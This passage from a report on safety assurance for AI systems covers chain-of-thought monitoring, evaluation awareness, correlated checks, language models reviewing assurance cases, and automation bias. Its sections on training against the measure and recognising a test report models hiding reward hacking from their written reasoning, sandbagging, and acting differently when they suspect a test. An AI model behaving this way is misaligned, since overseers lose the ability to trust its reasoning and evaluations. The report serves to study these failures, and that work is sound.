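where rad = 1 means warning-level radiation, sw = 1 means Caution mode, and F means "at some point". In words, the robot is certain to be in Caution mode during warning-level radiation at least once. A wrapper that ignored the first warning and reacted to a later one could satisfy this. A faultless wrapper would fail it if there were any chance of a mission without warning-level radiation. The description calls for a formula that covers every warning: whenever radiation reaches the warning level during a patrol, Caution mode follows.

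The study is a demonstration, and the FDR4 property about speed commands comes closer to the intended guarantee because it applies to each reading. But an assessor who reads only the English description would think PRISM had checked more about the robot than it had, and would have to read the formula too to find the error.

### Training against the measure

A measure can also lose its meaning when developers train a system to score well on it. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can reveal "reward hacking", which means earning a high score through a shortcut the developers didn't intend. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, describes using GPT-4o to monitor the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini. This could expose far more hacking than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the training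 reward. Under light training pressure, this could produce agents that were more capable and better aligned.

In a less encouraging case that Google has since described, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached a model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61%, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

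If the 26% rise reflects a rise in the shortcuts themselves, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones increased from about 11 to 46. Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have missed this increase and reported a large improvement.

In a comparable run where the grading no longer covered the reasoning, discussion of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the size of the effect in one small run may not carry over to larger models. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

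A model's reasoning may become misleading even when the monitor is kept out of training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* replicates earlier hacking experiments on open models. In some runs, the researchers added a KL penalty, a common training term whose purpose is to keep a model close to its original behaviour. The models in those runs still learned to hack, but their reasoning read as though they were solving the problem properly.

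An assessor should therefore ask whether a measure cited in a safety case, or a similar one, was used in training. If so, a good score is weaker evidence. The automated alignment researchers' results were more persuasive because they also held on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

### Recognising a test

Some language models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Such a model can appear safer to assessors than it is if it acts more carefully under test, or less capable than it is if it underperforms on tests of dangerous skills ("sandbagging"). Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

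*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how reliably models recognise evaluations and how recognisable each test suite is. The second measurement would help an assessor decide how much weight to give a suite. But recognition makes a score misleading only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

*SayDo* (2026) tests models on hazardous robot tasks, both in single replies and in closed-loop control, where the model keeps acting on new camera images from a simulation. Among episodes with visible reasoning, that reasoning suggested the model suspected a test in 19% of the single-reply episodes and 6% of the closed-loop ones. Most of the episodes with signs of suspicion came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it showed suspicion and 39% of the others. The other two open-weight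 models also acted unsafely less often when they showed suspicion.

Suppose a model acts unsafely at these two rates and suspects a test in a fifth of its test episodes. It would act unsafely in 36% of test episodes (0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39%), compared with 39% of episodes in real use if it never suspected a test there. If it suspected a test in every test episode, the test would show a rate of only 24%.

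This calculation assumes that suspicion causes the caution, which the comparison can't establish. A blatant hazard might make a scene look more like a test and also make a refusal more likely. The researchers found no systematic influence on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model's reasoning identified the scene as a simulated evaluation and raised the possibility that refusing was correct. The model then guessed that the expected response was to pour the liquid, and poured it.

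*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on eight experiments with 37 open models, warns that benchmark scores can become "optimistic upper bounds" on how safely a model will act. That is a sensible working assumption, but the pouring episode suggests that it won't always hold, because a model may also take a risk when the test seems to reward it. If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention suspecting a test, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. *SayDo* found no such suspicion in the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2, and the GPT models returned reasoning too rarely to support a firm conclusion. As the Google case shows, a model's reasoning can leave out factors that affect its actions.

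### Faults shared by the check and the system

A check can miss an error in a system because it contains the same error. A telecoms architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues wants separate AI systems to write a program and the guardrails around it, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only people to test their own code. If one AI misreads a requirement, it may make the same mistake in both the program and its tests, and the program will pass.

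Using a different supplier may not be enough. Bengio and colleagues note that separately developed models can share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. It is less clear how often this makes a check fail in practice, since the architect was describing a design rule and did not report a measured failure rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to make safety depend on a "guard", a simpler component that can stop or override the AI. The robot's safety wrapper is a guard, and it needs little more than a radiation reading. But a guard for a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which usually takes machine learning. If fog hides a lorry from both the car's main software and its guard, the guard won't intervene.

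### Several checks with the same blind spot

A safety case that cites three automated checks may seem to have three layers of protection. If each check misses 10% of real faults and the misses are independent, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of faults leave no trace in the data that all the checks use. Every check misses these. For each check to miss 10% overall, it must also miss about 5.3% of the remaining faults, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10. The share that all three miss is then

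0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%,

about 50 times the figure for independent checks.

| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

Each check has a 10% miss rate in both columns, so engineers can't tell which column applies by testing the checks one at a time.

Misses can overlap even without a complete blind spot, because some faults are harder to find than others. Let *θ* be the probability that a certain kind of check misses a particular fault, and let *p* be the average of *θ* over all faults. If two such checks err independently on each fault, the share that both miss is

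E[*θ*²] = *p*² + Var(*θ*).

The probability that two checks of the same kind both miss a fault is normally higher than *p*², because the variance is zero only if every fault is equally hard to find. For two different kinds of check, the probability can be lower than *p*² if the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. For example, a sound static analyser will flag a division by zero that occurs once in a million runs, while tests are better at revealing that an image has gone to the wrong patient.

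Checks that agree can still miss the same thing. *SayDo* used a classifier to count suspicion in the models' reasoning, then compared it with a revised version and with a classifier from a different model family. The results agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so the count is unlikely to depend on the quirks of one classifier. But none of the classifiers could detect a suspicion that the model never wrote down.

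The X-ray network would have the same difficulty if it used the same stored images to measure version 7's overall sensitivity, check for differences between scanners and compare it with a rival product. A fourth analysis of those images would add less assurance than outside information, such as records of later cancer diagnoses.

If any one of a set of checks can raise the alarm, engineers can safely assume that the set is at least as sensitive as its best check, even if they don't know how much the checks' misses overlap. The rule changes when a system needs several parts to work together. Zhao suggests using the lower of the two robustness scores for a pair of image classifiers that vote on an answer, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would give 0.6. But if both classifiers must be right for the pair to be right, and they fail on different images, the pair could be right only 40% of the time.

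To support a claim that the combined checks catch more faults than the best single check, engineers can plant known faults and count how many get past every check. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% get past would take about 3,000 planted faults, with at least one check catching each. The result might not apply to kinds of faults that nobody had thought of.

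## Language models that write and review safety arguments

Tests, analysers and monitors supply evidence, but someone still has to write the argument that connects that evidence to a claim, and an assessor has to read the argument. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of so much text may comment on its presentation and neglect the argument.

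Researchers have tried using language models to draft the hazard analysis, draft the assurance case, search it for defeaters, and review the finished case. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) classifies 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Of these, 38 relied mainly on writing a good prompt, and another 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them. Only 14 dealt with assurance cases or defeaters. The prompting studies generally found that models produce useful suggestions quickly, but also miss rare hazards, repeat themselves and propose weak remedies.

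### Drafting hazard analyses and assurance cases

People try to automate hazard analysis because the lists it produces grow so fast. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask what happens if it is missing, comes when it shouldn't, comes at the wrong time, or lasts too long or stops too soon. They then look for four kinds of cause behind each unsafe command. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that engineers could have to analyse 80 unsafe commands and 320 scenarios for a small system with 20 commands.

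Early experiments with this method went badly. Diemert and Weber found that less than half of a model's output was correct, and another group found that about half was. These results, from 2023 and 2024, are now mainly of historical interest because the models were weaker, and in one of the studies each prompt contained a single command, with no information about the whole system. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full control diagram, along with the losses and hazards that engineers had already listed, and asked for 50 items at a time. They report that the output was highly accurate.

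But they count an item as incorrect only if it has nothing to do with the system or its surroundings, or if the model invented it. This measures how many of the suggestions are worth keeping, but does not measure how many hazards are missing from the list. The test system also came from the published STPA handbook. Gangopadhyay and colleagues warn that models may have seen public examples like this during training, in which case a good score partly reflects memory.

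The usual format for whole assurance cases is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram with boxes for claims, arguments and evidence. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) summarises earlier results. GPT-4 had moderate success at drafting GSN cases but lacked knowledge of the specific field. A 2025 comparison found the models' drafts "relatively good", but not good enough to certify a critical system without human intervention.

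### From source documents to a reviewed argument

Gangopadhyay and colleagues think researchers have focused too much on generating text. Their proposed pipeline for medical devices produces short statements, each linked to its source. The supplier of the X-ray model could use it when version 8 replaces version 7.

The supplier first collects the device's documents, such as requirements, design descriptions, the risk file, test reports and complaints. Most of these are private, so a model is unlikely to have learned them in training. The supplier puts the documents in a controlled store, and a search tool retrieves the passages relevant to a given question. The model then drafts candidate items in the format of a chosen method, for example a row in a failure table or a fragment of a safety case.

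A critique step follows, which flags items with weak sources, contradictions or low confidence. Finally, a qualified engineer opens the sources, accepts, changes or rejects each item, and records the reason. An item might look like this (the entries are imaginary):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | After a scanner update, images arrive with black and white reversed, and version 8 fails to flag a tumour |
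| Sources | Complaint 41; image format requirement 3.2 |
| Assumption | The software that loads the images doesn't correct the reversal |
| Result of the critique | Warning: no test report covers this scanner |
| Engineer's decision | Accepted; new test required before release |
| Review again if | The loading software or the scanner changes |

The engineer can now write the sub-claim that version 8 handles images from every scanner in the network, and cite the new test as evidence once it exists. If a later complaint mentions the same scanner, the tool should retrieve this item, propose an update and request new approval. The model may also score how severe or likely a harm is, but Gangopadhyay and colleagues want engineers to treat these scores as suggestions, because a score given without its assumptions can mislead a reviewer.

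The proposal is a design with a planned evaluation but no measured results yet. Source links should make invented items much easier to catch. They help less with hazards that appear in none of the supplier's documents, and the proposal includes no guarantee that the list will be complete.

### Searching for defeaters

A model can also challenge an argument by identifying possible flaws, called defeaters. In a 2024 study by Viger and colleagues, GPT-4 produced defeaters for two real assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. For each defeater, it had to state what the flaw was, where it lay in the argument and why it mattered. One defeater was that the CERN case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss. The reviewers found the descriptions of the flaw and its location specific,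 but the explanation of why it mattered too general.

Two experts scored each part of the 172 defeaters as 0 (absent or unusable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). They often disagreed, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.02 (no better than chance) to 0.44.

Rohlinger and colleagues tried to automate the scoring by training classifiers mainly on defeaters where the experts agreed and testing them on those where the experts differed. Their preferred classifier reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 to 0.69 against either expert alone. The overall score can be higher than the scores against each expert only if an answer counts as correct when it matches either one.

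That test is easy to pass. On the "why" part of the 42 cruise control defeaters, the experts gave only 1s and 2s, and their published totals and kappa imply that in 40 cases at least one of them gave a 2. A program that always answered 2 would therefore match at least one expert 95% of the time. The classifier answered 2 in 40 of the 42 cases. Rohlinger and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce subjectivity. It is consistent, but these results give little reason to think it can tell a good defeater from a poor one.

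Teams also need to track what happens to a model's suggestions. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 46 papers to derive 16 requirements for recording a defeater. Each card records who or what raised the doubt and with what expertise, which version of the system it concerns, why it matters, how the team resolved it and what risk remains. It also keeps the exchange of challenges and replies, including rejected ones, so if a model proposes 200 defeaters and an engineer dismisses 190, an assessor could see why. The paper applies the cards to two case studies and leaves user studies to future work.

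### Reviewing a finished case

Yu and colleagues gave four GSN cases to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cases covered a lane management system, a pump that gives patients painkillers, a messaging server, and part of a self-driving car. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the links between claims and evidence, whether the structure is correct, whether the wording is complete and clear, and whether the argument is convincing. Three prompt styles and five runs of each combination produced 960 reviews.

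The models rated the cases from 1 (no change needed) to 5 (inadequate). Their average ratings were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but they disagreed over the individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, about what chance would produce. A developer who disliked one model's rating could therefore seek a better one from another model.

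The written comments were more useful than the ratings, provided the model was prompted to identify each issue, describe it and suggest a fix. With this kind of prompt, DeepSeek-R1's comments averaged 1.1 to 1.4 for informativeness, where 1 is best, compared with 2.65 to 3.35 for a plain prompt. For example, it pointed out that the pump's case included a claim that overdoses had been dealt with, but nothing to support it. But all four models sometimes made things up, such as elements that were not in the case. They also failed to list every duplicated label when told to, which a few lines of ordinary code could do without error.

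The study can't show what share of real flaws the models caught, because companies keep such material confidential and there was no reference list of flaws to compare with. One of the researchers graded all 960 reviews for how informative, coherent and useful they were, but a review can get full marks on all three and still miss the most important flaw. The four models are also well behind today's best. Newer models would probably write better reviews, but the same grading method still wouldn't show what share of real flaws they caught.

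### TASTE: a test of research judgement

The *TASTE* benchmark (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models' judgement with that of experts on which of two AI safety research proposals is better. This task is similar to reviewing a safety argument in that no experiment or answer key can settle the question quickly. But the benchmark tests judgement of research proposals, not safety cases, so a score on it is at most indirect evidence of how well a model reviews safety arguments.

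Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions, most of which came from real research projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. The four researchers assigned to each question scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart.

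Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do by comparing these preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The preferences and scores agreed 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Confidence intervals were about ten points either side, so this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Every other model scored within the range that guessing would produce, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of agents. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort.

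Some errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so part of the gap may be fairly easy to close.

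Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people. For now, doing well on general tests of agents evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement of research proposals, although 92 pairs are too few to rank the models against each other.

The human results are just as relevant to assurance. Across all levels of confidence, researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time before discussion, barely above chance, and 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Discussion seems to have helped mainly by making strong confidence a better sign of agreement, though these groups are small. Requiring a two-point gap between the scores raised agreement further.

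Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others arose because someone had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix.

### Deference to another tool's evidence

A model that reviews a safety case reads the output of other tools, such as test reports and analysers' findings. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured how models respond when that output is false. The models audited C and C++ functions, each in a vulnerable version and a patched one. Along with the code, they sometimes received notes from a static analyser. Some notes were true, while others gave a false assurance that a missing safety check was present or a false alarm that an existing check was missing.

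A false assurance might state that a function checks the length of a patient's name before copying it into a fixed space in memory, when the code given to the model contains no such check. In 16,572 audits covering 916 pairs of functions and 11 model configurations, these assurances were far more harmful than false alarms. False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for one model, and by 13 to 19 points for four of the seven models in a later replication. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model searched for the check and found it. True notes improved accuracy by only two points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

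People also tend to follow a tool's output without checking it enough, which is called automation bias. A model placed between an analyser and an assessor therefore can't be relied on to filter out the analyser's errors, and it is weakest at this where an error does the most damage.

Warning the models didn't reliably help. One instruction, which described the assurances as claims to verify, gained 18 points at first but failed on new data. Checking the notes before the audit worked better. The model compared each note with the code in a separate call, and the auditor then saw which notes had failed. In a test planned in advance on 300 unseen pairs, this recovered 12 points of accuracy under false assurances and didn't reduce accuracy when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

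A smaller pilot study with 30 pairs suggests that checklists can make a model's judgements less accurate. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs. When it worked through the analyser's facts as a checklist, it did so in only five or six, because it was more likely to call a function safe once it had completed the list.

Liu and Gao studied isolated functions, where the model can see the code that proves a note is false. A reviewer of a safety case often sees only a summary of a test, while the raw results are kept elsewhere. The effect could be larger in safety cases, but we can't assume the figures would be the same. The advice to verify a tool's reassurances in a separate step, before a model relies on them, carries over more easily than the figures do.

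### Models as a panel of experts

Some assurance methods ask experts how probable it is that a claim is true. Their answers vary, and outsiders can't easily reproduce them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes replacing the experts with language models in a Delphi exercise. Traditionally, experts in a Delphi exercise give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their estimates.

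The proposed version uses 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, each told to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. Each instance estimates a probability, receives a summary and estimates again. The process ends after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the estimates falls below 10 percentage points. The final figure is an average that gives more weight to instances whose estimates changed little between rounds.

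As a trial, the panel estimated the probability of eight defeaters in a safety case about cyberattacks. It put seven between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model would scheme and get around fine-tuning, at 19%. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were 4 to 7 percentage points, which supports the claim that the method is reproducible.

Repeatable answers can still be wrong. All 50 experts are the same model, so they are likely to share its mistakes. Write each estimate as the true probability *t*, plus a shared error *b*, plus an individual error *eᵢ*. Ignoring the feedback between rounds, the simple average is

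*t* + *b* + (*e*₁ + … + *e*₅₀)/50.

If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, averaging 50 of them reduces the standard deviation to 20/√50, or about 2.8 points, but doesn't change the shared error, *b*. Repeating the exercise ten times measures the scatter but not *b*. A stronger model might have a smaller shared error, but using more copies of the same model wouldn't reduce it.

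The proposal does include one test against real outcomes. On 100 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is evidence of accuracy and the best reply to the objection. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events are more likely than others. If 40 of 100 events happen, a forecast of 40% for every one is perfectly calibrated. The panel's forecasts were in fact less extreme than those on Metaculus. The same test also isn't available for many defeaters, because there is no date on which anyone will learn the answer.

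If a fragment of the safety case has seven independent parts, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. That leaves 0.7 percentage points of doubt per part, a small fraction of the panel's variation between runs. Ranking defeaters is a more modest use, but seven of the eight are so close together that a single run could easily put them in the wrong order.

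There are similar doubts about human estimates. Graydon and Holloway found that proponents of numerical confidence methods usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or against historical records, and that some methods gave implausible results. In interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed such methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using their own figures only for comparisons, such as deciding which part of a case needs more work.

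### The sceptics and the replies

In 2025, Graydon and Lehman of NASA reviewed the published work to see whether language models can perform assurance tasks. According to a summary by Yu and colleagues, Graydon and Lehman concluded that a definitive answer requires more research.

A second objection, which Rohlinger and colleagues attribute to Graydon, is that some studies count any hazard or failure condition as a defeater. "Unless there is unexpected wind shear" is a reasonable challenge to the claim that a drone can fly safely, but a proper safety analysis should already have listed that hazard. This differs from a logical flaw, such as citing tests in calm weather to support a claim about all weather. Producing many challenges like the wind shear one doesn't show that a model can detect bad reasoning, and a general search for defeaters may not be a substitute for the safety analysis.

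Those who favour the tools mostly respond by narrowing what the models are used for. Diemert and colleagues propose weighing the risks and benefits of each use separately. Yu and colleagues, who describe that group's conclusions as in line with the NASA review, recommend using models as assistants and having people refine the models' reviews. Raeisdanaei and colleagues doubt that a model can judge how severe or controllable a hazard is. They argue that it is better suited to suggesting what could go wrong, because an engineer can discard bad suggestions, and outside suggestions may counter the engineer's confirmation bias.

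This is a good answer for a model that adds ideas to an engineer's own list. It doesn't cover treating an argument as more likely to be sound because a model finds no flaws in it, since that use depends on how many flaws the model misses. Researchers could measure this by planting known flaws, including errors of reasoning, in assurance cases and counting how many a model finds. If it found 90 out of 100, its sensitivity to flaws of those kinds would be between about 83% and 94%. Yu and colleagues' material would do for an easy first test, since two of their four cases already contain duplicated labels that anyone can count.

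## What human assessors contribute, and how they fail

Throughout a safety case, people choose which hazards to ask about, judge how serious a failure would be in a particular setting, notice questions missing from the argument, and decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Testing how many planted flaws a model finds also requires someone to decide which flaws are worth planting.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care, using past spending on their health care as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. It predicted spending accurately and would have passed a check against that target. Obermeyer and colleagues found the flaw by asking whether spending was the right thing to predict. In their simulation,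 using a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

People don't always ask such questions, and often they can't. Hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. An outside study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had worked with the alerts every day, but they saw them one patient at a time, so they couldn't see the overall error rates.

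### Five dimensions of safety competence

Siddique divides the competence behind such judgements into five dimensions. The questions in the last column apply them to the imaginary X-ray network.

| Dimension | What it covers | A question it might prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | How the system works and how failures spread through it | Could a badly exposed image hide a tumour from the model? |
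| Standards expertise | Safety standards and approval procedures | Does each retraining need a new clinical safety case report? |
| Operational experience | How systems fail in practice | What do staff do when the flagged queue is too long to clear? |
| Contextual understanding | How the setting changes the severity of a failure | Is a late report worse at a hospital with a long wait for CT scans? |
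| Judgement | A sense of risk that comes from comparing past predictions with outcomes | Have earlier tools with this test score done as well in use? |

Few people are strong in all five dimensions. A compliance specialist may know a standard by heart and still miss a new kind of failure, while an academic may understand the theory but have seen few systems break. Siddique therefore recommends teams whose members make up for one another's weaknesses. The last three dimensions develop over years of seeing predictions succeed or fail, so giving a language model more documents would not supply them. Siddique leaves open whether AI systems could acquire them in some other way.

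Siddique's framework is a proposal that has not been tested. Siddique has not measured the five dimensions or checked whether a team that covers them all finds more hazards. The point about feedback also applies to people. An assessor who approves ten systems and never hears how they performed has little chance to develop judgement in this sense, and companies usually keep their incident records private.

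### More documents, less understanding

Automation can make this worse by removing the work through which people come to understand a system. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, argues that tools may produce more safety documents, faster and with fewer inconsistencies, while fewer people understand the system, its assumptions or its remaining risks. Researchers studying novice programmers call this gap "epistemic debt". As the software does more, its owners' understanding doesn't grow enough for them to correct or maintain it.

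Reviewers may not notice gaps in their own understanding. People tend to believe they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it step by step, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A fluent, consistent safety case could easily encourage that belief.

Bloomfield uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding, in which people who understand a topic can use what they know to explain, predict and act, not just repeat it. They may rely on simplifications that are "true enough" for the purpose, provided they know what the simplifications leave out. Bloomfield proposes two documents to make this understanding visible.

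An Understanding Basis is a structured argument that the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. It sets out the evidence, simplifications and doubts, and the events that could overturn the account. It also includes "designed friction", meaning pauses and prompts that make reviewers work through the reasoning instead of accepting a tool's output.

A Personal Understanding Statement comes from one person involved in the decision, who explains what they understand and why it is enough, so that others can challenge it. It covers the system and its setting, the reasoning, the evidence on both sides, the remaining doubts, and how the person will communicate and revise the judgement. If we borrow the Manchester figures again, the network's clinical safety officer might write:

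> I am deciding whether version 7 of the model may sort adult chest X-rays from GP referrals. The model changes the order in which people read the images, but a person still reads every one, so a cancer that it fails to flag waits in the ordinary queue. In the main test, the model flagged 95.9% of 1,282 X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. We need at least 95%, and the true figure could be as low as 94.8%. I am assuming that the model will perform as well on next year's patients as on these stored images. The test included only cancers where the first report described an abnormality, so I don't know how the model handles cancers that radiologists overlook. My main worry is that people may read unflagged images less carefully. Each month we will compare new cancer diagnoses with the original X-ray reports, and I will send the results to the department heads. This decision does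 not cover version 8, and I will review it if a hospital changes its scanners or if the share of flagged images moves outside 18% to 26%.

A language model could write this statement in seconds, so the text alone is weak evidence of the officer's understanding. Bloomfield suggests testing reviewers by giving them a plausible but logically flawed output, asking them to retell a formal argument as a story, or taking away the tool to see whether they can still defend the Understanding Basis. This work is preliminary, and trials have not yet shown whether either document improves decisions.

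A study of colonoscopy gives some reason to try the test without the tool. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In procedures without AI, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. It also measured skill at spotting growths, which is narrower than understanding a system.

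### Following wrong advice and missing what the tool missed

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a tool's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't report it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the classic experiment on both in 1999. As Skitka describes it in *Automation*, eighty students performed a simplified flying task in which they steered, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

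The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times (65%). Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

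The aid still helped overall, with an average of 88.67 correct responses compared with 83.68 without it. It added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked (0.13 per event) and reduced them by about six on the 12 where it failed (0.52 per event). At those rates, the benefit would disappear if the aid failed on about 20% of events, assuming people responded to it in the same way. But this calculation counts every event equally, and in safety work one missed event can outweigh many small gains.

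Professionals make the same errors. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In another study, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined a set of difficult cases with cancers that the AI had missed. They caught a median of 71% of these cancers when they worked alone, but only 39% with the AI's prompts on screen.

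*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds of error with software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to alert them, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software.

These experiments are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size in daily work. The 27 radiologists received wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 test cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on their readings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point with the general public and found that both groups followed wrong AI advice in less than a tenth of cases. A good tool can also be worth having despite automation bias. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers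 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common.

Errors of omission are probably the greater concern for safety assurance. An assessor with a clean analyser report is in much the same position as the students whose aid gave no alert, except that the assessor may have no gauge to check.

### Rare problems and drifting attention

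People also miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare, even without a tool. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner that used an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study of the same effect in experts, who missed 30% of cancers mixed into their normal clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

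Part of the explanation is that people become less willing to report a target. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell targets from other items. If *H* is the share of targets a person reports and *F* is the share of false alarms on harmless items, then

ability: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]/2,

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations. Suppose a reader catches 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless images, so *d′* is 2.56 and *c* is 0. If the threshold rises to 0.6 while ability stays the same, the reader catches only 75% of targets, and false alarms fall to 3%. Among 1,000 images with ten targets, total errors drop from about 100 to 32, but misses rise from 1 to 2.5. The shift is sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, and harmful where a miss costs far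 more than a false alarm.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose substantially (a standardised difference of 1.80), but there was no reliable effect on their ability to tell whether one was present. The threshold rose about as much for professionals as for novices. The true increase may be smaller, because small studies reported larger increases, a sign of publication bias. Telling people after every image whether they were right made the increase larger, presumably because most of the feedback confirmed that no target was there.

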